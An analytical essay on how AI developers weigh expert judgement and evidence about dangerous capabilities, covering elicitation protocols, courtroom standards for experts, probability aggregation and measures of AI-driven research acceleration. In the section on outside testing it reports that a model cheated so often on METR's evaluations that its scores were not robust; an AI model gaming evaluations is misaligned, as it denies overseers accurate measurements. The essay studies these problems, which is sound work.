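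Mistakes in setting a threshold are harder to notice, because they affect every later result. The Frontier Model Forum describes "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model has the abilities that experts believe attackers lack. These mislead if the experts have picked the wrong bottleneck. A "threat simulation" stages a large part of the attack from start to finish, so evaluators don't have to assume which step is the obstacle. To avoid disputes over the results, Gekker and colleagues suggest a fairly concrete threshold for software developers who attack infrastructure from the inside: the model writes malicious code that spreads through a network and will probably evade standard security products. Experts could still disagree about whether evasion is probable, but they would know what to look for.

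Expert advice on what to conclude is the hardest kind of judgement to interpret. An expert who recommends treating a model as High might think it has an 80% chance of meeting the threshold, or might put the chance at 10% but greatly fear missing a dangerous model. Evaluators should therefore ask for her probability separately from her advice, and let whoever is responsible for the decision weigh how bad each kind of error would be.

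### What a court would make of "this model would help a novice"

American courts have long experience of deciding when to listen to experts. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable expert testimony away from juries. It suggested that they consider five factors:

- whether anyone can test the expert's technique, or has done so
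- whether other specialists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- how often it gives wrong answers
- whether there are standards that control its use
- whether the field generally accepts it

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets out the requirements for expert testimony. The committee notes printed with it in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2023) explain that no single factor has to be decisive. The expert must be qualified by knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The side that calls her must show that it is "more likely than not" that her knowledge will help the court, that she has sufficient facts or data, that her methods are reliable, and that her opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case.

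The phrase "more likely than not" entered the rule in December 2023. Daniel Capra, who drafted proposals for the committee responsible, gives the background in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). Many judges had been letting juries decide whether an expert had enough data, which the judges were supposed to decide themselves. Forensic experts were also claiming more certainty than their methods allowed. In a digest of cases that Capra gave the committee, such overstatement appeared in about a quarter of reported federal criminal cases. The committee rejected an explicit ban on overstatement, partly because members feared endless disputes over words like "definitely". Instead, it reworded the last requirement so that judges would compare the expert's opinion with what the method can support.

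Suppose a virologist questions a model for a week and concludes that it would help a novice do dangerous laboratory work. Her experience could qualify her as an expert, and transcripts of the sessions would provide some of the facts and data she needs. The rule allows opinions that rest mainly on experience, but she would have to explain how her experience led to her conclusion. The notes warn judges against simply "taking the expert's word for it".

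Her opinion does much worse on testing and error rates. To measure how often such opinions are wrong, researchers would need experts to judge many models and novices to then try those models in a laboratory. Active Site's trial with 153 novices provides only one such comparison, which isn't enough to calculate an error rate.

The opinion must also fit the facts of the case. The virologist got good answers from the model, but her claim is about what a beginner would do with them. A beginner might ask worse questions, or understand the answer and still spoil the experiment. Judges can exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion, and this opinion seems a likely candidate for exclusion. A narrower opinion would fit better, for example that the model correctly explained 40 out of 50 failed experiments, and that beginners in her laboratory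 often fail for those reasons.

An expert can pass these tests and still be wrong. The notes in the U.S. Code describe reliability as a lower standard than correctness, and a judge may admit two experts who contradict each other. A developer could likewise require every expert to state their method, data and any known error rate before a committee weighs their opinion.

But a developer should use the Daubert factors to decide how much weight an opinion deserves, rather than exclude opinions that fall short, as a court would. Suppose it starts with a credence of 4% that a model is dangerous and applies safeguards above 5%. An unreliable warning with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 would raise its credence to about 6%, which is above the threshold. If it excluded the warning, it would stay at 4% and apply no safeguards. The factors should apply equally to an expert who says that the model would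 *not* help a novice, since nobody has measured the error rate of that opinion either.

### Asking several experts without letting one lead

Several experts usually give a better estimate than one, provided that they don't just follow whoever speaks first or is most senior. Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting judgements while limiting this influence. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2022) write in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* that people use expert elicitation when data are absent or uninformative and a critical decision can't wait. Decisions about dangerous capabilities often have to be made under these conditions.

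In the Delphi method, experts answer privately, a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary, and they revise their answers over one or more further rounds. They can learn from one another without knowing who gave which answer. The usual aim is consensus, which can be a weakness because they may move towards the middle just to finish the exercise.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private rounds but adds a discussion. Hemming sets out the steps in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*. The organizers recruit a diverse group, whose members study the problem separately and give a first anonymous estimate. After seeing how their answers compare, they discuss the differences with a facilitator and make a second anonymous estimate. They don't have to agree, because the organizers combine the second estimates mathematically.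 The discussion is mainly useful for finding out that one person has evidence the others lack, or that two people have read the question differently. In a capability assessment, for instance, one expert may have assumed that "novice" means a biology student and another that it means anyone.

To estimate a quantity with the IDEA protocol, experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, their best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* describes a trial in which 76 participants, in eight groups, estimated the outcomes of 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The researchers later compared the estimates with what happened and concluded that the protocol can improve judgements at reasonable cost. Nobody can check an estimate of a pandemic's probability this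 way within a useful time.

Roger Cooke's "classical method" weights experts by their answers to calibration questions, to which the organizers know the answers and the experts don't. Each expert gives a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time. If only 5 out of 10 ranges contain it, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since someone with accurate 90% ranges would do that badly about once in 600 attempts. An expert could get a good record by giving enormous ranges, so the weights also depend on how narrow the ranges are. Experts with poor records may get no weight.

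This works only if doing well on the calibration questions predicts doing well on the real one. For AI, organizers could ask about benchmark scores due next month, or about a finished but unpublished trial. But someone who predicts benchmark scores well may still know little about how beginners behave in a laboratory. In *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, Soares, Colson and colleagues compare five protocols for health care decisions, including these three, and note that there was no prescriptive guidance on which to use.

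### Turning three opinions into one number

Suppose three experts put the chance that a model meets a threshold at 5%, 20% and 60%. The plain average is about 28%. The alternative is to average in log odds, which means converting each probability to odds, averaging the logarithms and converting back. It gives the same result as taking the cube root of the product of the odds:

(1/19 × 1/4 × 3/2)^(1/3) ≈ 0.27

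Odds of 0.27 to 1 correspond to a probability of 21%. If a precaution is worth taking when the probability is above 25%, the developer would take it if it used the plain average but not if it used the average in log odds.

The plain average makes sense if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be that one. The average in log odds makes more sense if all three are interpreting the same evidence with some error, and an error that doubles the odds is as likely as one that halves them. The two averages also treat extreme opinions very differently, which becomes clear if the lowest estimate changes from 5% to 0.1%.

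| Method | Estimates of 5%, 20% and 60% | Estimates of 0.1%, 20% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 27% |
| Average in log odds | 21% | 7% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |

Averaging in log odds lets one expert who is very confident that the model lacks the capability pull the group's estimate down by two thirds, and an expert who says 0% can force it to zero. That is fine if she has decisive evidence, but dangerous if she is overconfident or wants the model released. A plain average protects better against mistaken reassurance, but it also keeps the estimate high if one expert is needlessly alarmed.

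A technical advantage of averaging in log odds is that the result is the same whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. Suppose a test result arrives and all three experts accept that its likelihood ratio is 3. Averaging in log odds gives 45% in either order. Plain averaging gives 46% if the experts update separately first, but 54% if their probabilities are averaged first and the average is then updated.

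Weighting experts unequally can change the combined estimate more than the choice of combining method does. Suppose three experts give estimates of 5%, 20% and 60%, and their answers to calibration questions give them weights of 60%, 30% and 10% respectively. The weighted arithmetic mean is 15%, but with the weights reversed it is 42.5%. Organizers should therefore fix the weights and the method before they see the estimates, and publish the individual estimates alongside the combined one.

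### How good experts' predictions have been

The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, has tested experts' judgement of AI several times. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. Participants predicted when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's set of troubleshooting questions. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

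The experts also estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. No one can check the second figure directly, but a later survey gives some reason to doubt that experts would stand by it. In that survey, begun after o3's result, the median forecaster still put the risk of a similar disaster in 2028 at 0.3%. The participants and the exact definition differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, people may raise their estimates sharply when asked about a hypothetical test score, then raise them much less when a model achieves it.

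Experts also underestimated progress on a hard programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years ahead of that forecast. However, a comment on the post points out that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The Wilson interval for 5 out of 15 runs from about 15% to 58%, so the true rate might have been only slightly above the forecast for 2026. The problems also change over time. But the Forecasting Research Institute had found underestimates on three earlier benchmarks too, so chance on one small test is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

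Predictions about people erred in the opposite direction from predictions about test scores. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial before they were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Share of novices expected to complete the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
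| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, but with 17 virologists, none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. If the difference is real, it may be because people with years of laboratory experience forget how hard the work is for beginners. It seems clearer that knowledge of viruses didn't make people good at predicting how novices would do, which is the kind of prediction the virologist in court wanted to make.

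Experts underestimated how well models would score, then overestimated how much the models of the time would help, so it would be a mistake to always adjust their opinions in the same direction. If a developer asked them only whether a model had "dangerous biological capabilities", the two errors might partly cancel, but nobody could tell which was larger. It's better to ask separately about the test score and about what a novice could do with a model that achieves it.

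Parry and colleagues also tried something close to performance weighting. They picked the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions with known answers, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak was 0.18% among these 15, compared with 0.3% for everyone. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the whole group, where the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Using 12 questions to choose better forecasters evidently won't settle how dangerous AI is.

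### Interests, secrets and shared sources

Developers pay many of the experts who assess their models, and often employ them. An expert who wants to be hired again may hesitate to hold up a release. People who work on a danger may also have reasons, including funding, to judge it serious. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it. This helps, but both groups may still work for a company that wants to sell the model.

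Judges may consider whether an expert's opinion grew out of independent research or whether she formed it in order to testify. This is harder to apply to AI, since many evaluators work on little besides these assessments. The notes to Rule 702 make a similar allowance for fields that exist mainly to serve the courts. Evaluators can still prevent a developer from shopping for opinions. If each of ten experts has an independent 20% chance of wrongly declaring a dangerous model harmless, there is an 89% chance that at least one will do so. A developer that asks all ten could then quote only a reassuring answer, so it should name its experts beforehand and report every answer.

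Secrecy makes such problems harder to detect. Publishing the full details of a biological test could help an attacker, and some experts rely on classified information. Outsiders also can't see how much the experts contributed to OpenAI's expert-led assessments of Astra. But a developer can usually publish how many experts it used, what it paid them, what it asked them in general terms, how much they disagreed, and how well they did on harmless tasks with known answers. It can also let an independent reviewer see the rest.

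Even honest experts may add little information beyond the first expert's if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose three experts each start with a credence of 20% and end at 60%. If they have all read the same report from the developer, their agreement is worth roughly one opinion, and the group's credence should stay near 60%. If each has independent evidence, each expert's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 6 (odds of 1.5 divided by odds of 0.25). The three ratios multiply to 216, which raises the starting odds of 1 to 4 to 54 to 1, or 98%. Every method of averaging gives 60% in both cases because averaging uses only the experts' credences, so the organizers have to ask the experts what they have read.

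For the same reason, agreement after a discussion isn't necessarily a sign of accuracy. When Parry and colleagues showed their forecasters the trial's results and each other's estimates, then surveyed them again, the new estimates were much closer together. The forecasters were presumably responding in part to real evidence, but they may also have been moving towards the group.

### Adding an expert's opinion to a test result

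An expert's opinion can be used in Bayes' rule like a test result, if someone can estimate how often the expert would give that opinion about capable and incapable models. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 20% probability that a model has the capability, and the model passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 3. An expert then judges the model capable. She does so for 90% of capable models and 30% of incapable ones, so her judgement also has a likelihood ratio of 3.

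If the opinion is independent of the test, the ratios multiply and the evaluator's credence rises to 69%. If the expert based her opinion only on the test score, the credence stays at 43%, its value after the test alone.

Most real cases lie in between, and the general rule is to ask how informative the opinion is once the test result is known:

odds after both = odds before × ratio of the test × ratio of the opinion, given the test result

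Suppose polished but useless answers can fool both the test and the expert. She might then approve 60% of the incapable models that have passed the test, instead of 30%, while still approving 90% of the capable ones. Her approval now has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 instead of 3, and the evaluator ends with a 53% probability that the model has the capability. The expert is as skilled as before, but her approval adds less evidence because she shares a weakness with the test.

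Evaluators can reduce the overlap between an expert's opinion and the test result by asking for her opinion before she sees the score, and by giving her different material, such as a fresh session with the model instead of the test transcripts. They should also ask how likely she thought the capability was before she saw that material. If she moved from 20% to 60%, her evidence multiplied the odds by 6. If she moved from 50% to 60%, it multiplied them by only 1.5, which would move an evaluator who starts at 20% to about 27%. If her 60% already takes the test result into account, the evaluator mustn't count that result again.

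### Overall judgement, explicit models and safety cases

After collecting the evidence, a committee can form an overall judgement, calculate an answer from an explicit model, or write a structured argument that others can challenge. OpenAI uses the first method when its Safety Advisory Group exercises "holistic judgment". The case for it is that experts notice things nobody thought to include in a formula, such as a high score on questions whose answers had leaked. A committee can also give less weight to a flawed test without having to invent a number for how flawed it was.

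Without an explicit model, outsiders can't find the source of a disagreement. If one committee member says 30% and another 70%, they may differ about the starting credence, the test or the expert, and they may not know which themselves. An explicit model lets them find out by changing one input at a time. In the last example, a starting credence of 20%, a ratio of 3 for the test and a ratio of 1.5 for the expert's opinion led to 53%. Lowering the starting credence to 5% reduces the answer to 19%, while changing the expert's ratio to anything between 1 and 3 gives answers from 43% to 69%. If the committee can do only one more thing, it should probably examine the starting credence.

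*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses an explicit model to get from capability test results to the risk of an attack, and six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed it. Many of the inputs to such a model are still expert guesses, so the result can look more scientific than it is. People also disagree about what consequences follow from a test result. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten superforecasters what hypothetical results on AI research tests would imply, to find out where they disagreed most.

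A safety case divides the main claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, into smaller claims, each with its own argument and evidence. In Assurance 2.0, a method for writing safety cases, writers also look for reasons each claim might be false and record the doubts that remain. This suits capability findings well because people can state and challenge a claim such as "the model was trying its best" even if nobody can put a number on it. But a safety case doesn't produce a probability by itself, and readers of a long argument may miss one weak step among many strong ones.

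A safety case can also be well organised without anyone understanding it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that people now write safety cases under great time pressure and with AI tools that produce coherent text on demand. They propose that decision-makers should show they can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and should list what they don't understand. They tried the method on two scenarios, including one about an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They also designed tests for decision-makers but haven't yet given them to anyone, so we don't know whether the tests would identify someone who had only skimmed the safety case.

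They ask authors to list the simplifications in a case and justify each as "true enough" for the decision in hand. This is useful whichever approach a committee prefers. Treating the test and the expert as independent is one such simplification, and it raises the answer from between 43% and 53% to 69%. That makes no difference to a precaution with a 5% trigger, but it determines whether a precaution with a 60% trigger is taken, so in that case the committee would need to find out how much the two pieces of evidence overlap.

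A sensible compromise is to calculate an answer first and then let the committee depart from it, provided the committee writes down its reasons and its own probability before learning anything more. Later trials could check some of these predictions, such as whether novices do better with a given AI model. After enough checks, a developer could calculate how often its committee's departures had improved on the calculated answer. Overall judgement would then have an error rate that a court could ask about.

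## Judging AI research ability from its effects

A committee deciding whether a model can speed up AI research has evidence that it lacks for biological weapons, because the developer's own staff already use the model for AI research every day. The committee can count the tasks the model completes, ask researchers how much the model helps, and check whether new models are improving faster than before. But a company whose research speeds up has usually also hired more people and bought more computing power, so faster progress doesn't by itself show that the models caused it.

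Developers track AI research ability because a model that has it can help build a better successor, which can then do more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls this process recursive self-improvement. Unlike help with weapons, this process can begin inside the company before anyone outside has access to the model.

### Assistance, substitution and speed

OpenAI and Anthropic define the capability differently, and Anthropic changed its definition in 2026.

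| Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model's impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months |
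| Anthropic, when it judged Claude Opus 4.6 | The model can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at Anthropic |
| Anthropic, after the 2026 rewrite | The model can fully substitute for Anthropic's research staff, or progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause |

OpenAI's High threshold depends on how much a model helps, so a model that fails at half of an engineer's jobs could still meet it by running in dozens of copies on the other half. Anthropic's substitution condition doesn't allow this, because if a model writes all the code but can't choose the next experiment, the company still needs its researchers. OpenAI could therefore declare a model High while Anthropic found that an equally able model fell short, even if the companies agreed about what both models can do.

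Anthropic's current threshold is also much harder to reach than its old one, since replacing a whole research staff requires far more capability than replacing its most junior member. A Claude model found to be below the current threshold in late 2026 could therefore still be well above the one Anthropic used in February.

The two companies also apply words of probability to different things. OpenAI tests a model when there is a "plausible chance" that it has the capability, and works on safeguards when it "appears likely" to have it. Anthropic's threshold requires that progress has actually doubled, and uses "plausible" only for whether automation is the cause. If progress has doubled and Anthropic's credence that automation is responsible is 30%, the model meets the threshold, since 30% is surely enough to make that cause plausible. The model would not meet a threshold that required automation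 to be the *likely* cause.

The weaker word makes sense here because the cause of faster progress is hard to establish. But it only helps after progress has doubled, and by then the capability has been affecting research for a while.

### Task suites and real tasks

Developers used to test research ability with programming and machine-learning tasks that a computer could score. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of this kind, according to its system card, meaning that it scored too high for them to help rule the capability out. As with the easy biology tests, a pass was only weak evidence that the model had the capability.

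OpenAI now also studies the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. It estimates how long each task would take a person and whether the agent completed it alone.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real tasks, so they avoid the problem that a test might not resemble the work, but they aren't a random sample. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the figures, notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of well-specified tasks and 10% of messy ones. If the share of well-specified tasks rose from 26% to 72%, the overall success rate would double from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents. But staff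 may well have delegated harder tasks instead, since people tend to give harder work to a more capable assistant, and the improvement would then be larger than it looks. OpenAI could check how much the agents have improved by having new ones repeat a fixed sample of the March tasks.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Checking for them can use up most of the time saved. If a task would take a researcher three hours and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating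 it saves her 1.38 hours on average before checking. If checking takes half an hour, she still saves nearly an hour per task, but if it takes an hour and a half, doing the task herself is faster on average.

The agents' running time is even weaker evidence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, and that by October the figure per researcher had reached 5.7. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science. It also reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour range had needed at least one human intervention.

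Some critics think these records should replace benchmarks altogether. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show agents handling much shorter tasks than METR's time horizons suggest. He finds that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He is probably right that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score. But the change in what staff delegate also affects his trend, and could make the growth look slower than it is.

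### What researchers say about their own work

When the suites stopped being informative, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 staff whether three months of work on Opus 4.6's supporting tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so.

Even if those 16 were a random sample, up to about 17% of the staff could have held the opposite view, by the same calculation that bounds a success rate after 16 failures. The follow-up is a bigger problem. Anthropic went back to respondents who had at first given more favourable answers, and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Clearing up misunderstandings is reasonable, but people who answered "no" can misunderstand a question too. Suppose 4 of 16 people say yes, and a quarter of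 people change their answer when asked again. Asking only the 4 again leaves 3 in favour. Asking all 16 again also moves 3 of the other 12 to yes, for a total of 6.

In a larger survey with more concrete questions, OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

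The headcount answer can be compared roughly with the High threshold. If a team with agents and 40% fewer people got as much done as the full team without agents, each remaining person would be doing the work of 1/0.6, or about 1.67 people. The median respondent therefore valued each person's agents at about two thirds of a colleague. An assistant worth a whole colleague would raise the 1.67 to 2, and researchers should then be willing to give up half the team. Since an engineering assistant may contribute less than an average member of a research team, the median answer is at least close to the threshold.

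However, the trade was hypothetical. Teams that have arranged their work around agents would also suffer more from losing them suddenly than from never having had them, which would inflate the answers. People can even be wrong about whether AI tools speed them up or slow them down. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are long out of date, so we can't use the trial to estimate the effect of current agents, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to distrust surveys like these.

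OpenAI's researchers were also asked who came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some working on the first and largest stage said they had developed solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said that an agent had suggested important ideas. These answers are consistent with the model being a strong assistant, and they are evidence against the claim that it could replace the staff.

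### Faster progress and its causes

The most direct evidence would be a change in how fast models improve. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

The second rate is 17% higher than the first, far from double. Even this difference may not be real, because the two estimates cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. A doubling would also take time to notice. In three months, a rise of 14 points a year adds 3.5 points and a rise of 28 adds 7, a gap that one unusually good model could explain. After a year the gap would be 14 points, which is much harder to explain away. An index is therefore better for confirming an acceleration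 than for giving early warning, because a year of faster progress would already have passed.

A steeper slope would still not show how much of the speed-up came from AI. Suppose a company's rate of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of its research labour and computing power. If it doubles its computing power and hires 30% more researchers, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.6 without any automation. For the rate to double, AI would then have to raise each researcher's output by only about 54%. If staff and computing power stayed constant, AI would have to quadruple it.

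Both rival explanations apply to OpenAI. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but Help Net Security reports that the rise coincided with more available computing power as well as wider use of Codex. OpenAI also hired new staff, which partly explains why the time its people recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September.

Anthropic had to make this kind of judgement in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reported that the trend in its models' capabilities had bent upwards but attributed the gains the company could identify to human research. The attribution may be correct, but it depends on Anthropic's private knowledge of which ideas mattered and who had them. If a researcher thinks of a method and an AI agent runs the two hundred experiments that make it work, the method will probably be credited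 to the researcher.

### How much of the research Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, is meant to measure automation directly by estimating the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

Anthropic notes that it used its own models to make the ratings, which could inflate the result if they give Claude too much credit. The February figure limits how much of the 26% this bias could explain. If the same rating method had wrongly counted a fifth of human-led work as Claude's, it would have reported about 20% in February as well. Rating error could explain the rise only if it had grown since then, for example because newer agents describe their work more confidently and the rating model gives them more credit as a result. Anthropic could check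 this with little effort by having people who didn't know the model's ratings score 400 randomly chosen pieces of work, which would give an estimate accurate to within about 4 points.

Even if the 26% is right, it implies much less than a doubling of research speed. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. Research can't go twice as fast until Claude does at least half the work, however quick it is. The true speed-up could be larger, because Claude presumably also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because agents have to wait for computing power. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its own research, where tasks that are hard to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time and slow down the rest of the work.

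### From Claude Opus 4.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra

When Anthropic judged in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, it was already finding it hard to rule the capability out with confidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the decision to release the model, but wrote that Anthropic's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give a reliable answer for Opus 5. His criticism of the method was fair even if the answer was right, because the evidence included saturated tests and a survey of 16 people.

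In June Anthropic took a precaution without declaring its threshold met. The system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), described new limits on Claude's effectiveness when users ask for help developing frontier language models. Anthropic justified the limits by citing "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". It evidently thought the acceleration large enough to withhold from competitors but too small to meet the threshold. A 30% speed-up, for example, would be valuable to a competitor but far short of a doubling.

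Anthropic later assessed more models, up to Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and found no sustained doubling of progress. Requiring the doubling to be sustained guards against false alarms from a single good quarter, but it delays a finding by the months the company waits to see whether the doubling lasts.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that none of the three models in that family reached High for AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, also without a High finding in this category. Three days later, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. An intern is a lower standard than the mid-career engineer used to define High, so the announcement is consistent with the lack of a High finding, but the gap between the two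 standards is hard to measure.

On November 17 OpenAI declared that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold and that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol does not. In the passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI writes that it "determined" this, without the precautionary language it had used for biology in 2025. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that the GPT-6.2 version OpenAI added to ChatGPT the following week also meets the threshold.

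The task records and the survey fit this verdict, but they can't establish it. The records end in October, a month before the release, and they describe what agents at OpenAI did rather than what one particular model can do. Coding scores also don't explain why only one of the two models qualified. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. If the two differ as much as the findings imply, they must differ in something this benchmark doesn't measure, such as the ability to finish a long project. Otherwise, the threshold falls between two similar models, and it would be a mistake to treat only Astra as dangerous in this respect.

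OpenAI also calls Astra the first such model that it is deploying *externally*, which leaves open whether a model used only inside the company reached High earlier. For most dangerous capabilities, the public becomes exposed when a model is released. But a model that speeds up AI research has its main effect where the research happens, so the date when OpenAI first found that a model had reached High would be more informative than the release date.

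### What outsiders have been able to test

METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and could read the model's unedited reasoning. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that METR concluded the model does not enable fully automated AI research and does not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold. The model cheated so often that METR considered none of its time-horizon estimates for the model robust, so the conclusion presumably rests on other evidence. METR's conclusion concerns only Critical, the upper threshold, and does not support OpenAI's separate finding that the model was below High, because a model can be far from automating all research and still be as useful as an engineer.

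Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

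Two failures are weak evidence about a success rate, since a model that succeeded 77% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The original authors may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, the case studies illustrate well how engineering can succeed while the research fails. An agent like this could go a long way towards OpenAI's High threshold, which requires the kind of help an engineer gives, and remain well short of Anthropic's substitution condition. OpenAI's staff describe the same weakness, saying they are still better than the models at choosing which ideas to pursue.

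Safeguards can also distort outside tests of this capability. The limits Anthropic described in June made the model less effective on certain requests, and the title of Willison's post suggests that users would not be able to tell. An evaluator who tested the public version on frontier language model work might therefore have measured the safeguard's effect instead of the model's ability. Ruling out the capability requires a version without such limits, which only the developer can supply.

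### Companies as judges of their own acceleration

Both companies therefore decide whether they have met their thresholds mainly from data that outsiders can't inspect. They define what counts as a completed task, choose whom to survey, and judge when an acceleration has lasted long enough. Finding that they have met a threshold can oblige them to add safeguards, which gives them a reason to delay the finding. But research ability is also a selling point. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it said it believes the model is the best in the world for scientists.

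The companies can reply that nobody else could make this judgement, because the evidence consists of how their own researchers work. OpenAI adds that it publishes its indicators and wants the law to require all AI labs to do the same. thezvi credits OpenAI for declaring its model High, but doubts that the extra monitoring and alignment checks that came with this finding would be enough if it mattered most.

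The reply about publication is sound but incomplete. Naam could dispute the forecasts of rapid automation only because OpenAI had released detailed figures, and he says he could make little use of Anthropic's because it has not released comparably detailed data. But nobody can check the underlying ratings from published averages alone. Outside reviewers would need access to a random sample of tasks and to the company's figures for staff and computing power over the same period.

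Reviewers could separate the effect of the agents from other factors by withdrawing them at random and comparing the results. Companies will be reluctant to do this to whole teams. If researchers would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep their agents, losing the agents for three months would set their work back severely, and more so the closer the model is to the threshold. METR's trial with programmers avoided most of this disruption by randomising single tasks instead of people, so that everyone had AI tools for some tasks and not for others. A developer could do the same with a few hundred tasks. This would show how much the agents sped up those tasks, but not whether they sped up the company's research as a whole.
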